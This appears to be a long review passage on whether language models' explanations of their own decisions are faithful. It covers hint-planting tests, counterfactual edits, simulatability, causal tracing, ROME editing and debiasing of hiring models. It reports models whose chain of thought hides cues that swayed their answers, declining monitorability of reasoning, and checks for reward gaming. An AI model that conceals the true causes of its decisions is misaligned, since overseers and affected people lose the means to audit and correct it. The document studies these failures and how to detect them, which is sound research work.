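When o3 had to edit a house to raise its price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the table in 46% of cases. The edit is valid, but anyone could have guessed that a house with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of rooms would be expensive.

When asked for the smallest edit, the models failed in the opposite way by changing too little. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. For o3, validity fell from 100% to about 40%. An applicant who relied on such an explanation might spend a year gaining the experience it specified and still be rejected.

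Mayne and colleagues tested several alternative explanations for the failures. The trade-off persisted with three other distance measures and with twenty rewordings of the request. An unstable decision boundary didn't explain the failures either. When they reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under every wording. Difficulty with the arithmetic can't explain o3's results, since the model picked the nearest of four houses correctly in all 1,000 trials.

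The more likely problem is that the models don't predict their own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces and never found it trying to work out what its own answer would be. It often wrote as if some other model would judge the edited house. Explicitly telling it to predict its own answer raised validity only from 21% to 23%. This may be because ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

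*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results with film reviews and with pairs of sentences, where the model had to judge how one sentence related logically to the other. The study tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. The share of edits that flipped the decision rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The edits also stayed close to the original text in most settings, so the larger models did not achieve their higher flip rates through longer rewrites.

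Kalyvas and colleagues found a trade-off when they changed the instructions. When the model had to name the evidence behind its decision and then edit that evidence, the edits became smaller and overlapped more with passages that human annotators had marked as important, but they flipped the decision less often. A person reading those explanations would probably find them more convincing, even though they were worse predictions of what the model would do.

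The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original, and could not know whether a smaller edit would have worked. The tasks also require different knowledge. Anyone who speaks English can reverse the verdict of a film review by replacing "terrible" with "great", without knowing anything about the model. Finding the age at which a particular model starts to predict an income above $50,000 requires knowledge of that model. A hiring decision probably requires both kinds of knowledge. A model may well be able to identify that a missing licence matters but be unable to predict whether four years of experience would have been enough.

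### Planting a hint

A tester can also check an explanation against a cause she has planted. She asks a question, asks it again with a hint added, and looks for cases where the answer changes. A faithful explanation should then mention the hint. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers and similar cues could sway models whose written reasoning never mentioned them. Similarly, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues that year inserted words that flipped a prediction and checked whether the explanation reflected them.

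In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that option when given the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint.

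For the five hints that added text, the models changed their answers in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ran from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with almost no relation to size. They also depended on the hint, and on who did the judging. The last column comes from a pipeline that searched for tell-tale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models:

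| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

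The 35.5% in the top row may be too low. Young ran each unhinted question only once, so some answers could have changed to the target option by chance. His sixth hint added no text and only listed the wrong option first, yet 186 answers still changed to it. If 186 of the 650 changes in the top row were accidental, and the reasoning in those cases correctly didn't mention the hint, the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50%.

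The gap between the judges is largest for the professor. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports that the pipeline accepted 883 explanations that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, while 2 disagreements went the other way. The phrase search accepts any mention of the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion, and a model can mention that opinion, claim to set it aside and then choose the option the professor favored. The choice of judge also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

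Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Young cites a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged influential hints 39% of the time. His own figure for that model is 74.8%, but this does not establish progress, because he used more explicit hints and a more generous definition of acknowledgement, and the hosted model may have changed in the meantime.

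Which text the tester can see also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had changed. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint only in its chain of thought, which many services hide or summarise. In 11.8%, it did not mention the hint at all. Someone who reads only the final answer would miss the hint in about two thirds of cases. The omission is not necessarily concealment, because Young's prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a letter with a brief justification did that. A fairer test of what an applicant would learn would ask explicitly for the reasons.

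### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that omitting a hint does not make an explanation unfaithful. A model's answer may depend on many things, and any short text has to leave some of them out, so the reasons it gives can be real even if they are incomplete. As evidence, they generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ explanations would mention the hint. For the professor hint, that chance approached 90% at $k=16$ in Gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 50% in the other two small models they tested.

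Repeated sampling barely helped when the hint was an answer key in the question's tags or a row of black squares beside the suggested option. Zaman and Srivastava also acknowledge a problem with the judge. By their own annotations, only 36% of the explanations it flagged as mentioning the hint did so, and it missed 69% of the real mentions. False alarms become more likely with repeated sampling. A judge that wrongly reports a mention 5% of the time would do so at least once in 56% of batches of sixteen.

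The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations is a good one, but it is of limited help to a rejected applicant whose name changed the decision. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés without mentioning race or gender, and its explanations for them could be either incomplete or unfaithful. If she sampled sixteen explanations, one might mention her name, but she would still need a paired run to find out whether that explanation was right.

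### Explanations that help an observer

The tests so far look for failures. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead measured whether a person who reads a model's explanation learns anything about how the model will behave. They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Harry Mayne is the first author of both this paper and the more pessimistic one on decision boundaries.

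A model receives a case, such as a description of a patient, and gives an answer with an explanation. Another model, the predictor, sees that answer and a second case that differs in one or two features, and guesses what the first model will say about it. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets and averaged over five predictors. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

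$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, and Acc is the share of correct guesses. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, it gains 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is about 33%. A negative value means the explanations made the guesses worse.

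Every model had a positive NSG, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The explanations raised plain accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The gain varied by subject, from an average of 6% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit to 43% on diabetes.

These results are compatible with the failures described earlier. An explanation that lists blood pressure as the main concern helps an observer guess the model's answer for a patient with lower blood pressure, even if the model cannot identify the reading at which its answer would change. The explanation only has to improve the observer's guesses on average, whereas a self-generated counterfactual fails whenever its edit does not change the model's answer. The study also used ordinary cases, with no planted cue for the explanation to omit.

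Most of the gain also has little to do with self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These replacements achieved an NSG of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The difference was statistically clear in all five families, so a model seems to have some information about itself that other models lack. But the replacements provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Much of a self-explanation may be sensible reasoning that any competent model would give for the case, which is often a good guide to what this model did.

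A model's explanation is a poor guide when the model did something unusual. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after seeing the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved, although that principle implied letting the car continue again. The men died in both versions.

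The models' explanations showed no general sign of hiding social bias. On the income task, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex, race or age did not. That is mildly reassuring for hiring, though the descriptions stated these attributes openly, whereas a job application usually signals race through a name or a college. An average gain is also weak evidence about whether a particular applicant's explanation is misleading.

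### Editing the written reasoning

If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a tester can change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Khanzadeh (2026) did this in *Project Ariadne* with an agent based on GPT-4o, replacing the first step of its reasoning with a contradictory one and letting the agent continue from there. Another model then compared the new answer with the original. The answers stayed essentially the same on 92% of general-knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but on only 20% of mathematical ones. Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning on factual questions is largely theatre.

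That conclusion goes too far. The agent rewrote all the later steps, so it could notice and correct the planted error, and Khanzadeh reports that it often did. In one case he made it begin by denying that humans cause climate change, and it still reached its original answer. An agent that reads its earlier reasoning and corrects an error there is still using that reasoning. The numbers are also questionable. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but gives his overall result for 30 audits, and percentages of 92, 96 and 20 would need at least 40 cases in total.

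Zaman and Srivastava avoid the problem of self-correction by keeping the reasoning fixed. They take the chain of thought that a model wrote with a hint in view, place it under the same question without the hint, and let the model give only its final answer. This measures an indirect effect, the part of the hint's influence that passes through the written reasoning:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x,c_h) - p(x,c)\big]$$

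Here $x$ is the question without the hint, $c$ is the reasoning the model wrote for it, $c_h$ is the reasoning it wrote when given the hint, and $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. Since the question is the same in both terms, any difference comes from the reasoning.

For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the written reasoning influenced the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. Some of this effect may be trivial, because a chain of thought sometimes states its conclusion, and a model that reads "the answer is B" will tend to answer B. In many settings, the hint also had a direct effect that bypassed the text. With the answer key in the tags, the direct effect was usually the larger of the two.

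A candidate's name might lead a screening model to write that the candidate's experience looks thin, and that sentence might then lead it to answer No. The stated reason would be a real cause of the decision, and an auditor who edited it would see the answer change. But she wouldn't learn why the model had judged the experience thin unless she also changed the name.

All of these checks depend on how much a model writes down. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that overseers were less able to detect misbehaviour from its written reasoning.

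### Training a model to mention what mattered

Training may help models explain their answers better. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded two 8-billion-parameter models for mentioning an inserted factor when it had changed their answer, and for leaving it out when it had not. In one of their examples, the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to help. If inserting the word "secretly" changes the answer to taking credit, the explanation should mention that word.

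Computing the reward requires no human judgement of what a good explanation looks like. The training program runs the model with and without the insertion, records whether the answer changed ($I=1$ if it did) and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion ($M=1$ if it did), and gives the reward when $I=M$. Over a dataset, Cheah and colleagues score the model by the correlation between $I$ and $M$. This corrects a weakness of ordinary hint tests, which count only cases where the answer changed. A model could get a perfect score on those tests by mentioning every hint it saw, but its correlation would be zero.

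Before training, the correlations were close to zero. Afterwards they reached 0.664 on the kinds of question used in training and 0.691 on new kinds. For example, a correlation of 0.66 would result if the insertion changed half the answers and the model mentioned it in 83% of those cases and in 17% of the others. Cheah and colleagues also checked whether the model was gaming the reward by copying long stretches of the prompt or by writing shorter explanations to avoid risky mentions, and concluded that neither accounted for the gains.

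In another experiment, they trained the models to answer Yes or No when asked whether a given insertion had changed their decision. The correlation between those answers and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the same models still failed to mention the influential words when asked to explain their decisions. So an auditor may learn more by asking a specific question, such as whether the name made a difference, than by asking for reasons in general, at least with a model trained to answer such questions.

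The improvement carried over poorly between kinds of insertion. Training Llama3.1-8B on random words made it somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion, but training it on opinions did not help with random words. Qwen3-8B showed no transfer in either direction. A firm that wanted its screening model to disclose the influence of names would probably have to train it on names, and on every other factor it cared about. It would still have to run the paired prompts, since they supply the reward.

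## How does causal tracing find the internal states a decision depends on?

Paired prompts can show that a candidate's name changed a screening decision, but not where inside the model the name had its effect. An investigator with white-box access can look for that location by activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run into another and measuring how much the output changes. Causal tracing repeats this across many layers and tokens to map which states affect the output. Researchers developed the method on short factual sentences, which have a known right answer and few tokens, so most of the evidence about how well it works comes from factual recall rather than hiring decisions.

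### Three runs

Meng and colleagues run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, they leave the prompt unchanged and save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent "The Space Needle" at the input to the first layer. The noise obscures which building the sentence is about, so "Seattle" becomes less likely. The third run starts from the same noisy input, but they replace the hidden state at one chosen token and layer with the one saved from the clean run, then let the remaining layers compute as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored state carried information that the answer depends on.

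Call the correct answer $o$ and the restored state $h$. Let $P(o)$ be the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, $P_*(o)$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}(o)$ its probability in the corrupted run with $h$ restored. The total effect (TE) of the corruption and the indirect effect (IE) through $h$ are

$$\text{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o) \qquad\qquad \text{IE}(h) = P_{*,h}(o) - P_*(o)$$

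Averaging over $n$ statements gives the average total effect and the average indirect effect (AIE):

$$\text{AIE}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\text{IE}_j(h)$$

Sentences differ in length, so the average covers states that play the same role, such as the layer 15 state at the subject's last token.

Two parts of the map are predictable. A token's states depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the states before the subject are identical in the clean and corrupted runs, and restoring them changes nothing. Restoring the last token's final state always brings back the whole answer, because the model computes its answer from that state alone. The map is informative about the states in between. However, their indirect effects need not sum to the total effect. If the same information passes through ten states in turn, restoring any one of them may recover most of the answer, and the ten indirect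 effects will then add up to several times the total effect.

### What the map of GPT-2 XL looked like

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements completed correctly by GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. In the clean runs, the model gave the right word an average probability of 27.0%. Noise with three times the usual spread of the embeddings cut this to 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

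Restoring a single state had a strong effect in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected. It also had a strong effect earlier, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle"). The average indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, nearly half of the total effect. But Meng and colleagues report in an appendix that restoring this state raised the probability to 15.0%, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points, so the size of the peak is less certain than its location.

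The early peak is surprising because the model has not yet read "is in downtown" when it processes the end of "Needle", so it can't yet determine which fact about the Space Needle will be relevant. It seems to collect information about the Space Needle as soon as the name is complete, then select the relevant part at later tokens.

The investigator can restore only what the attention block or the feed-forward block added to a state, rather than the whole state. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward contributions had a peak effect of 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, which fits its role in moving information between tokens. These figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together, because restoring a single layer's contribution generally had a negligible effect.

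Individual statements vary a good deal around the averages. When GPT-2 XL recalls where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive state is at "Mitsubishi", not at "Electric". When it recalls who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive state is at "Windows". In some statements, no subject token stands out. An applicant who wants to understand her own rejection therefore needs a trace of that particular decision.

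### Cutting the feed-forward blocks out of the route

A state at layer 5 affects the answer through later computations, including the feed-forward blocks in later layers at the same token. To test whether the effect depends on those blocks, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state as before, but fixed the feed-forward outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. The restored state could then affect the answer only through routes that avoid those blocks.

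States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in the higher layers kept almost all of theirs. Freezing the attention blocks instead did not produce this difference between layers. Meng and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has memorised about it. Above those layers, the hidden state already contains the information, so freezing the feed-forward blocks makes little difference.

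This is stronger evidence for the role of the feed-forward blocks than the comparison of 6.6 with 1.6 points, because it tests a route directly. However, it combines a clean state with corrupted outputs, a mixture that no natural input would produce.

### The same procedure on a pair of applications

In an example with invented numbers, two applications differ only in the candidate's name, and the model's logit difference between Yes and No is +1.2 for one name and −0.4 for the other. The auditor treats the run that ended in Yes as the clean run and the other as the corrupted run, although neither answer is necessarily correct. She copies the layer-20 state at the last token of the name from the Yes run into the No run. This raises the No run's logit difference from −0.4 to +0.9.

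Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide such a change by the gap between the two original runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0.9-(-0.4)}{1.2-(-0.4)} = \frac{1.3}{1.6} \approx 81\%$$

A recovery of 0% means the patch changed nothing, and 100% means it closed the gap completely. Here, one state out of many thousands carries most of the name's effect on this decision. The state at layer 20 also contains whatever the lower layers added at that token, so the result doesn't show that layer 20 itself produced the effect. The auditor has to compare neighbouring layers to see where the recovery begins and where it fades.

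That takes many runs, because an application of 800 tokens in a model with 40 layers has 32,000 hidden states. The auditor can skip every token before the name. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend starting with whole hidden states before moving to single blocks and attention heads. They also mention fast approximations for large models.

### Noise or a different prompt

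Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject with noise, while the auditor in the example swapped one name for another. The two methods can produce quite different maps. Zhang and Nanda compared them in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Restoring feed-forward outputs at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a hardly visible one with a swapped subject. Across several settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject.

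Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that noise pushes the model into states that didn't occur in training, so parts of it malfunction. They offer tentative evidence from the sentence "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which a small version of GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", making "John" the right answer, the heads kept the same pattern with the names reversed. With noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that direct this attention recovered the full logit difference after a name swap but only about half of it after noise.

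Noise does not always exaggerate the peak; on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapped prompts gave the sharper one. Meng and colleagues also found that their map kept its general shape under other kinds of noise, as long as the noise was strong enough to create a clear gap between the runs. Still, a swapped prompt seems better for a hiring audit, because the model might really receive either application.

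The choice of swap also determines what the investigator can find. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". If she replaces the Colosseum with the Louvre, she finds the states that carry the landmark. If she translates the prompt into Italian, she finds the states that carry the language. Exchanging "in the city of" for "in the country of" would show where the model represents whether the answer should be a city or a country. The comparison can't detect components that treat both prompts alike. Swapping names therefore doesn't show how the model weighs experience, even if experience matters far more to the decision.

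Swapping is less practical when the names differ in length, because the two prompts need the same number of tokens. If the tokenizer keeps one name whole and splits another into three pieces, all the later states no longer line up. The auditor then has to find names with the same number of tokens or, as Zhang and Nanda suggest for such cases, use noise instead.

### Restoring and damaging

The auditor can also patch in the opposite direction, copying a state from the No run into the Yes run to see whether the answer stays Yes. Restoring a state in an otherwise corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, while damaging a state in an otherwise clean run tests whether it is necessary for the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree and use simple logic to explain why.

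Suppose a component late in the model favours a Yes only when it receives signals from both A and B. Restoring only one of them has no effect because the other is still corrupted, but damaging either one removes the Yes. Now suppose a signal from either one is enough. Restoring either one brings the Yes back, but damaging only one has no effect because the other still works. An investigator who only restores or only damages components, one at a time, will miss A and B in one of these two arrangements.

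The second arrangement occurs in practice. In 2023 Tom McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled a component, later ones made up for about 70% of its contribution. A test that disables the component therefore shows only the remaining 30%, which makes the component look less important than it normally is.

In the invented example, suppose that copying the No state into the Yes run lowers the logit difference only from +1.2 to +0.9, or 19% of the gap. The state at layer 20 is nearly enough to produce the Yes, but the Yes hardly depends on it. Perhaps the name also affects the answer through the applicant's email address. If the auditor reported only the 81%, an engineer might remove the name's influence at that one state and find that the disparity remained.

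### What to measure, and over how many layers

Meng and colleagues measured effects in probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference more, because each component adds to the hidden state and these additions carry over almost directly to the logits. A component that adds 2 to the logit difference may move it from −1 to +1, which raises the probability of Yes against No from 27% to 73%. If other components have already brought the difference to +3, the same addition raises the probability only from 95% to 99%. In the invented example, the patch recovers 81% of the gap in logit difference and 84% of the gap in probability. If the auditor counts only the printed word, the patch recovers the whole gap, because the answer changes from No to Yes.

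Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that lower an answer's score. GPT-2 small contains two heads that lower the score of the correct name in the John and Mary sentence. In Zhang and Nanda's swapped runs, the original name had an average probability of 3%, so a patch could lower it by at most 3 percentage points on average. The logit difference detected both heads, but probability detected only one.

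More awkwardly for the original finding, the measure affects how special the last token of the subject looks. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at that token and divided by the sum for the middle tokens of the subject:

| Corruption | Ratio, measured in probability | Ratio, measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens had the larger combined effect. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model may lower the wrong answer's score, which looks like a recovery of the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's score separately.

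The result also depends on how many layers the investigator restores at once. Zhang and Nanda restored feed-forward layers one at a time, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring those layers together. Restoring them together gave peaks 1.40 times as high as the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The single-layer map had only a weak peak. Several layers may jointly do something that none of them does alone, or the restored block may keep corrupted information from getting through. The 6.6 points that Meng and colleagues found for feed-forward blocks are therefore the joint effect of ten layers, and each layer's share cannot be worked out from that figure alone.

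### From locating a fact to rewriting it

If tracing finds where the model recalls a fact, editing the model there might correct the fact. Meng and colleagues tried this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the second weight matrix, $W$, of one feed-forward block. They treat $W$ as a memory. Given a list of numbers $k$ that identifies the subject (the key), it returns a list $v$ that holds information about the subject (the value), so $Wk = v$.

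Suppose an editor wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. She obtains the key $k_*$ by running the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging what the block computes at the last token. She then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing little else about its picture of the Space Needle. Finally she updates the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

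Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, so the old key now returns the new value. The matrix $C$ summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, and the update uses it to keep changes to other memories small.

Meng and colleagues tested the edits on 7,500 false facts. After each edit they checked whether the model preferred the new answer to the old one, whether it did so when they reworded the prompt, and whether it still gave the correct answer for similar subjects:

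| GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | Also in rewordings | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where tracing had found the early peak. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that those layers store the facts.

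### Does the location of a fact predict where to edit it?

That comparison averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the agreement holds for individual facts. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit at layer 6 should work better for facts that tracing locates near layer 6 than for other facts.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured the tracing effect as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at that layer, and scored the edit by how much of the possible rise in the false answer's probability it achieved.

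At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The same layers are better to edit for nearly every fact, regardless of that fact's tracing results.

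This result may be partly a ceiling effect. ROME achieved 99% of the possible change at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing effect to explain. But a ceiling can't fully explain the result, because Hase and colleagues also found it with other measures of success, including rewordings and similar subjects, and with editing methods for which the layer explained much less of the variance.

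They also tried editing tasks closer to causal tracing. Tracing was a poor guide to inserting a falsehood, and it was also a poor guide to erasing or strengthening a fact. The task closest to tracing is one they call Fact Forcing, in which the editor adds noise to the subject, as in the corrupted run, and changes the weights until the model gives the correct answer anyway. Fact Forcing has no practical use, but it has the same input and goal as causal tracing. When they edited by fine-tuning, the tracing effect explained about 3% more of the variance in this task, compared with at most about 1.5% in the other experiments. The relationship was statistically clear but too weak to help choose a layer.

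Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't seem to hold the fact because each layer adds to a running sum, so a strong enough addition at one layer may override what several others contribute. On this view, tracing shows which states carry a piece of information during a run, but an editor needs to know where a change would have the desired effect. Their results don't challenge what tracing shows about those states, but they do undermine the argument that a successful edit confirms the trace.

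Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, make that last point more forcefully, using Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier research had selected the 16 heads whose states best distinguished true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed direction to those heads. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this simple edit worked much better at the selected heads than at 16 random ones. They then used training to find the best edit for a given set of heads. With the best edits, the selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning throughout the model, but random heads often did just as well. When they edited one head at a time, 5 of 24 randomly drawn heads matched the full fine-tuning, and none of those 5 was among the heads that distinguished true answers well.

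The experiment selected the heads using classifiers rather than causal tracing, so it does not test tracing itself. It does show that a successful edit can prove little if the editor is free to optimise it. ROME also optimises the value it writes into the model.

In a hiring model, tracing the name's effect to layer 20 gives no reason to expect that layer 20 is the best place to remove that effect. The engineer has to try corrections in several places and repeat the paired audit after each one.

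### Correcting a hiring bias without locating it

Karvonen and Marks reduced racial and gender gaps in hiring decisions by editing models' hidden states at every token and every layer. This didn't require knowing which states the bias passed through, so they did no tracing. They chose internal edits because instructions against bias failed once a prompt described a real company. When the prompt described Meta, the racial gaps were 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gaps vanished when the models reasoned in writing first, but came back when the prompt also demanded candidates from the top 10%. That last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet.

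The edit needs a direction for race and another for gender in each layer. To find the direction for race, Karvonen and Marks ran the model on short synthetic texts about decisions such as hiring and lending, averaged the hidden states over the texts that signalled a White person and over those that signalled a Black person, and subtracted one average from the other. They divided each number in the result by its usual spread and scaled the whole to length one, which gives a direction $u$. Each group's average has a position along $u$, and the midpoint between the two positions is $b$. During a hiring decision, the edit moves every hidden state $h$ to that midpoint:

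$$h' = h - \big(\langle h,u\rangle - b\big)\,u$$

Here $\langle h,u\rangle$ is the position of the state along the direction. If the average position in some layer is 3 for White-coded texts and 1 for Black-coded texts, the edit sets the position of every token to 2. This direction then gives later layers no information about which group a text belongs to. Karvonen and Marks first tried setting the position to zero, which worked for two models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint is probably safer because it lies between values that the model normally uses.

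They tested the edit on four open models, with 111 real résumés from information technology and several demanding prompts based on Meta and General Motors. Without the edit, the racial gap in interview rates reached 11 points. With it, the gaps for race and gender were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. In prompts that had produced no bias to begin with, the edit changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8%. To see whether it did other damage, they also gave the models MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam:

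| Model | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

This is a very good tradeoff for Mistral Small and Gemma-2, but a firm using Gemma-3 12B might hesitate to lose almost 4 points.

An earlier, more targeted method worked less well. In 2025, Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan looked for the part of the hidden state that encodes race in two smaller models. Karvonen and Marks report that erasing this part removed about half the bias and generalized poorly to other prompt templates. The models and tests differed, so this is weak evidence that blanket edits are better in general. But a blanket edit has an advantage when a name can affect the answer by several routes, because it acts on all of them.

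Its success does not show how an applicant's name affected the decision about her. Individual decisions can still depend on the name even when the net gap is near zero. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black against White and male against female, so a firm worried about age or disability would need new directions and a new audit.

### Tracing newer kinds of model

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J pass every token through the same feed-forward block in each layer. Many recent models instead use a mixture of experts, where each layer has multiple smaller feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. If restoring the layer's combined output brings back an answer, that doesn't show whether one expert was responsible or several contributed.

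Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, separated these possibilities in two models. They chose the layer and the expert on 128 facts and tested them on another 128, to guard against choosing ones that had scored well by chance. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the router picks 8 of 128 experts, restoring the expert output of layer 44 raised the logit difference between the true answer and a false one by 0.90. A single expert accounted for 0.46 of this, clearly more than the other active experts did on average. Patching in the same expert's contribution from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.03), so the original patch carried information about the particular fact. But the patch never made the true answer the model's top choice.

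The result was different in Mixtral-8x7B, where the router picks 2 of 8 experts. Restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but the expert that had looked best on the first set of facts contributed only 0.10, less than the average for the other active experts. The two experts the router picked did better together than randomly chosen pairs. Restoring the layer succeeded in both models, so an investigator who tested only whole layers would have missed this difference. Lu and colleagues patched only the last token of the prompt and kept the router's choices fixed, so their results don't apply to the earlier peak at the subject.

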